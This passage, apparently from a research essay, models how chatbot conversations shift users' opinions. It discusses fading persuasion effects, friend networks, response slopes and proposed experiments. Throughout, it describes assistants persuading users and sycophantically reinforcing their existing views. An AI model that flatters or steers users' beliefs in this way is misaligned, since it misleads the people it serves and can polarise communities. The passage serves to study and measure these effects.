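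Velez and colleagues found an intermediate result on a less partisan subject. Before their main experiment, they told a chatbot to present social media favourably to some users. The chatbot improved those users' attitudes toward social media by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports no fading after two weeks. Compared with a neutral chatbot, the persuasive one raised an index of moral persuasion by 0.107 at first and by 0.128 at the follow-up, but only about 50 people took part.

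A constant rate of fading does not fit these results. If 40% of an effect survived each month, about 0.01% would be left after ten months, far less than the 15% that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Perhaps most of the change disappears within weeks and the rest lasts much longer. However, the experiments covered different subjects, so comparing them is not the same as following one group over time.

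Fading also limits the total effect of repeated conversations. Suppose a user has one conversation a month, and each moves her opinion by the same amount. If 40% of the accumulated change survives each month, the total never exceeds 1.67 times the effect of a single conversation. If 90% survives, the limit is ten times.

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, changes that divide people fade faster than changes they share. Suppose assistants shift everyone's opinion once and people then stop using them. With λ at 0.3 and μ at 0.6, 34% of the shift remains after three rounds of conversation if everyone moved in the same direction, compared with 7% if the two camps moved apart. Experiments that recruit isolated individuals may underestimate how long a change would last if a whole community used the same assistant. The participants' friends have not used the assistant, so they pull the participants back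 toward their old views.

All of these experiments tested persuasion, usually against the user's existing view. A sycophantic assistant reinforces that view, and reinforcement may last longer than persuasion because the user has no unwelcome argument to forget or reject. To test this, researchers would have to assign some people to a more sycophantic assistant and others to a less sycophantic one, then follow both groups for months.

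### Stubbornness, friends and choice of assistant

Researchers can estimate stubbornness in small groups by asking members for their private judgements, letting them discuss these and then asking again. The values vary widely between people. In the group of four that Proskurnikov and Tempo use as an example, three members give their initial view 21–29% of the weight and the fourth never changes their opinion. An average stubbornness of 0.3 is therefore plausible for some groups, but a value measured in a short discussion among strangers may be far too low for someone's lifelong opinion about abortion.

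Neighbour similarity is easier to estimate, because there are records of friendships. *Exposure to Ideologically Diverse News and Opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) reports on American Facebook users who stated their politics. Among the friends of a typical liberal who also stated their politics, about 20% were conservatives. For a typical conservative, 18% of such friends were liberals. If all the other friends were on the user's own side, μ would be about 0.6, but some are moderates, so it is somewhat lower.

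But Facebook friends include old classmates and distant relatives, and people probably discuss politics with a smaller, more like-minded circle. If nine out of ten people in that circle were on the user's side, μ would be 0.8. An assistant that replaced these conversations would then need a slope above 0.8 to increase disagreement. Researchers could measure μ better by asking people and the friends they discuss politics with the same policy question, then comparing their answers. They would have to do this for each subject, because friends who agree about taxes may disagree about immigration.

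Sorting between assistants appears limited for now. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of American adults use ChatGPT and about a quarter use Gemini, but only about half use any chatbot, so at least about a fifth must use both. These people get more than one company's view unless they take all their political questions to the same assistant. Researchers could ask people which assistant they use for politics and compare the answers with each assistant's neutral point.

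### Why one chat does not reveal the response slope

A result in standard deviations describes how far users moved relative to the spread of opinion in the sample. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is 0.4 points if the standard deviation is 2 points, and 1 point if it is 5. The response slope describes how the assistant's answers differ between users with different opinions. The same amount of convergence can fit very different slopes, depending on how much weight users give the answer, as the earlier calculation for Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment showed.

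Suppose Ann has an opinion of 6, the assistant's neutral point is 0, and she moves to 5.4 after one chat. This could happen because the assistant answered 0 and she gave its answer 10% of the weight (k = 0), or because it answered 3 and she gave its answer 20% of the weight (k = 0.5).

To tell these apart, researchers have to place the assistant's answer on the same scale as Ann's opinion. They also need its answers to users with other opinions, because they cannot work out both the slope and the neutral point from a single answer. Starnini and colleagues describe formats that range from yes-or-no choices to the 11-point scale of the European Social Survey. The choice of format matters because a yes-or-no question would record no change when Ann moved from 6 to 5.4.

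Even if we score the answer, we cannot tell from one chat how stubborn Ann is. Suppose k is 0.5 and she gives each answer 20% of the weight. She might give the other 80% to her latest opinion, so that each chat starts where the last one ended, or to her initial opinion, which would make her stubbornness 0.8.

| Number of chats | Ann's opinion if she updates her latest view | Ann's opinion if she returns to her initial view |
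|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.40 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 4.86 | 5.34 |
| 5 | 3.54 | 5.33 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 5.33 |

The two possibilities look the same after the first chat but differ widely by the tenth, so repeated measurements would separate them, particularly if researchers recorded the user's opinion immediately before and after every chat. The change during a chat would show how much weight she gives the assistant, and the change between chats would show how quickly the effect fades or how strongly her friends pull her back. Scoring each of the assistant's answers would also show whether the slope rises as the assistant learns more about her.

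### Experiments that could settle the question

**Randomizing communities.** Researchers could assign whole student residences, villages or groups of friends to assistants with different slopes, and leave some communities without one. They would also survey people who don't use the assistant, since it can influence them through others. In some communities, they could give it to only half the members. If the other half's opinions changed, the effect must have spread through conversation.

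The main weakness of such an experiment is its small number of independent units. If opinions within a community correlate at 0.05, surveying 50 people in each of 200 communities provides about as much information as surveying 2,900 unrelated people. People also have friends in other communities, which makes the comparison less clear.

The effects may also be very small. In the calculation above, an assistant that supplied 5% of outside influence, taking that weight from conversation, widened the gap by only 0.016 points. If opinions within each camp have a standard deviation of 2 points, a single survey would need about 2 million unrelated people to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If the assistant's share were 25%, the survey would need about 76,000. Measuring the same people before and after, or recruiting communities of heavy users, would reduce these numbers.

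The eight-week persuasion experiment by Velez and colleagues shows that researchers can run their own assistant for thousands of people. They let participants import their preferences from the assistant they already used and gave them four weeks to get used to the new one before the experiment began. A study of sycophancy could follow the same plan but randomly assign participants to assistants with different response slopes, keeping the neutral point and the amount of factual information the same.

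The main weakness is that ordinary conversations contain little politics. After five weeks, only a third of the users whose chatbot was meant to argue about basic income had seen it mention the subject. Velez and colleagues then added suggested topics and an economic news story to the platform, and the share rose to 60% by the end. Such prompts produce more data but make people's use of the chatbot less natural. Small effects are also hard to detect. Even with thousands of participants, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect only if it was at least about 0.05 standard deviations.

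An AI company could release a new model version to a random group of its users a few months before the rest, and invite people in both groups to answer opinion surveys. This would reach far more people than any academic panel. Releasing the version by region would also capture some of the effect of users' conversations with other people, which a comparison of individual users would miss.

The two versions have to run at the same time, because political events can change conversations overnight. Zu compared American conversations before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. Afterwards, users' political messages contained more opinions, more emotional language and more extreme positions, while no comparable change occurred in other countries. If a company had updated its model that day, researchers who only compared conversations before and after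 the update could have wrongly attributed these changes to it.

The main weakness of this design is that an update usually changes accuracy, style and many other things along with sycophancy. A company could avoid this by changing only the instructions that affect agreement. Testing a less sycophantic version against the current one would be safer than making the assistant more sycophantic for research.

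**Retraining with and without user data.** A developer could train two versions from the same starting model, adding recent user conversations to the data for only one. Asking both the same questions would show how far those conversations move the neutral point. Suppose users' average opinion is 1, and the neutral point is 3 without their conversations and 2.6 with them. The conversations have moved it 0.4 of the 2 points toward the users, which implies that users' average opinion has a weight of 20%.

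To observe the retraining loop, the developer would have to give the two versions to separate communities, collect new conversations and retrain each version on its own users' data. A single round would show that user data affect the model, but not whether the effect grows over several rounds. The experiment's main weakness is that both versions would still learn from public text by people who have used earlier assistants, so the comparison would underestimate the effect of the whole loop.
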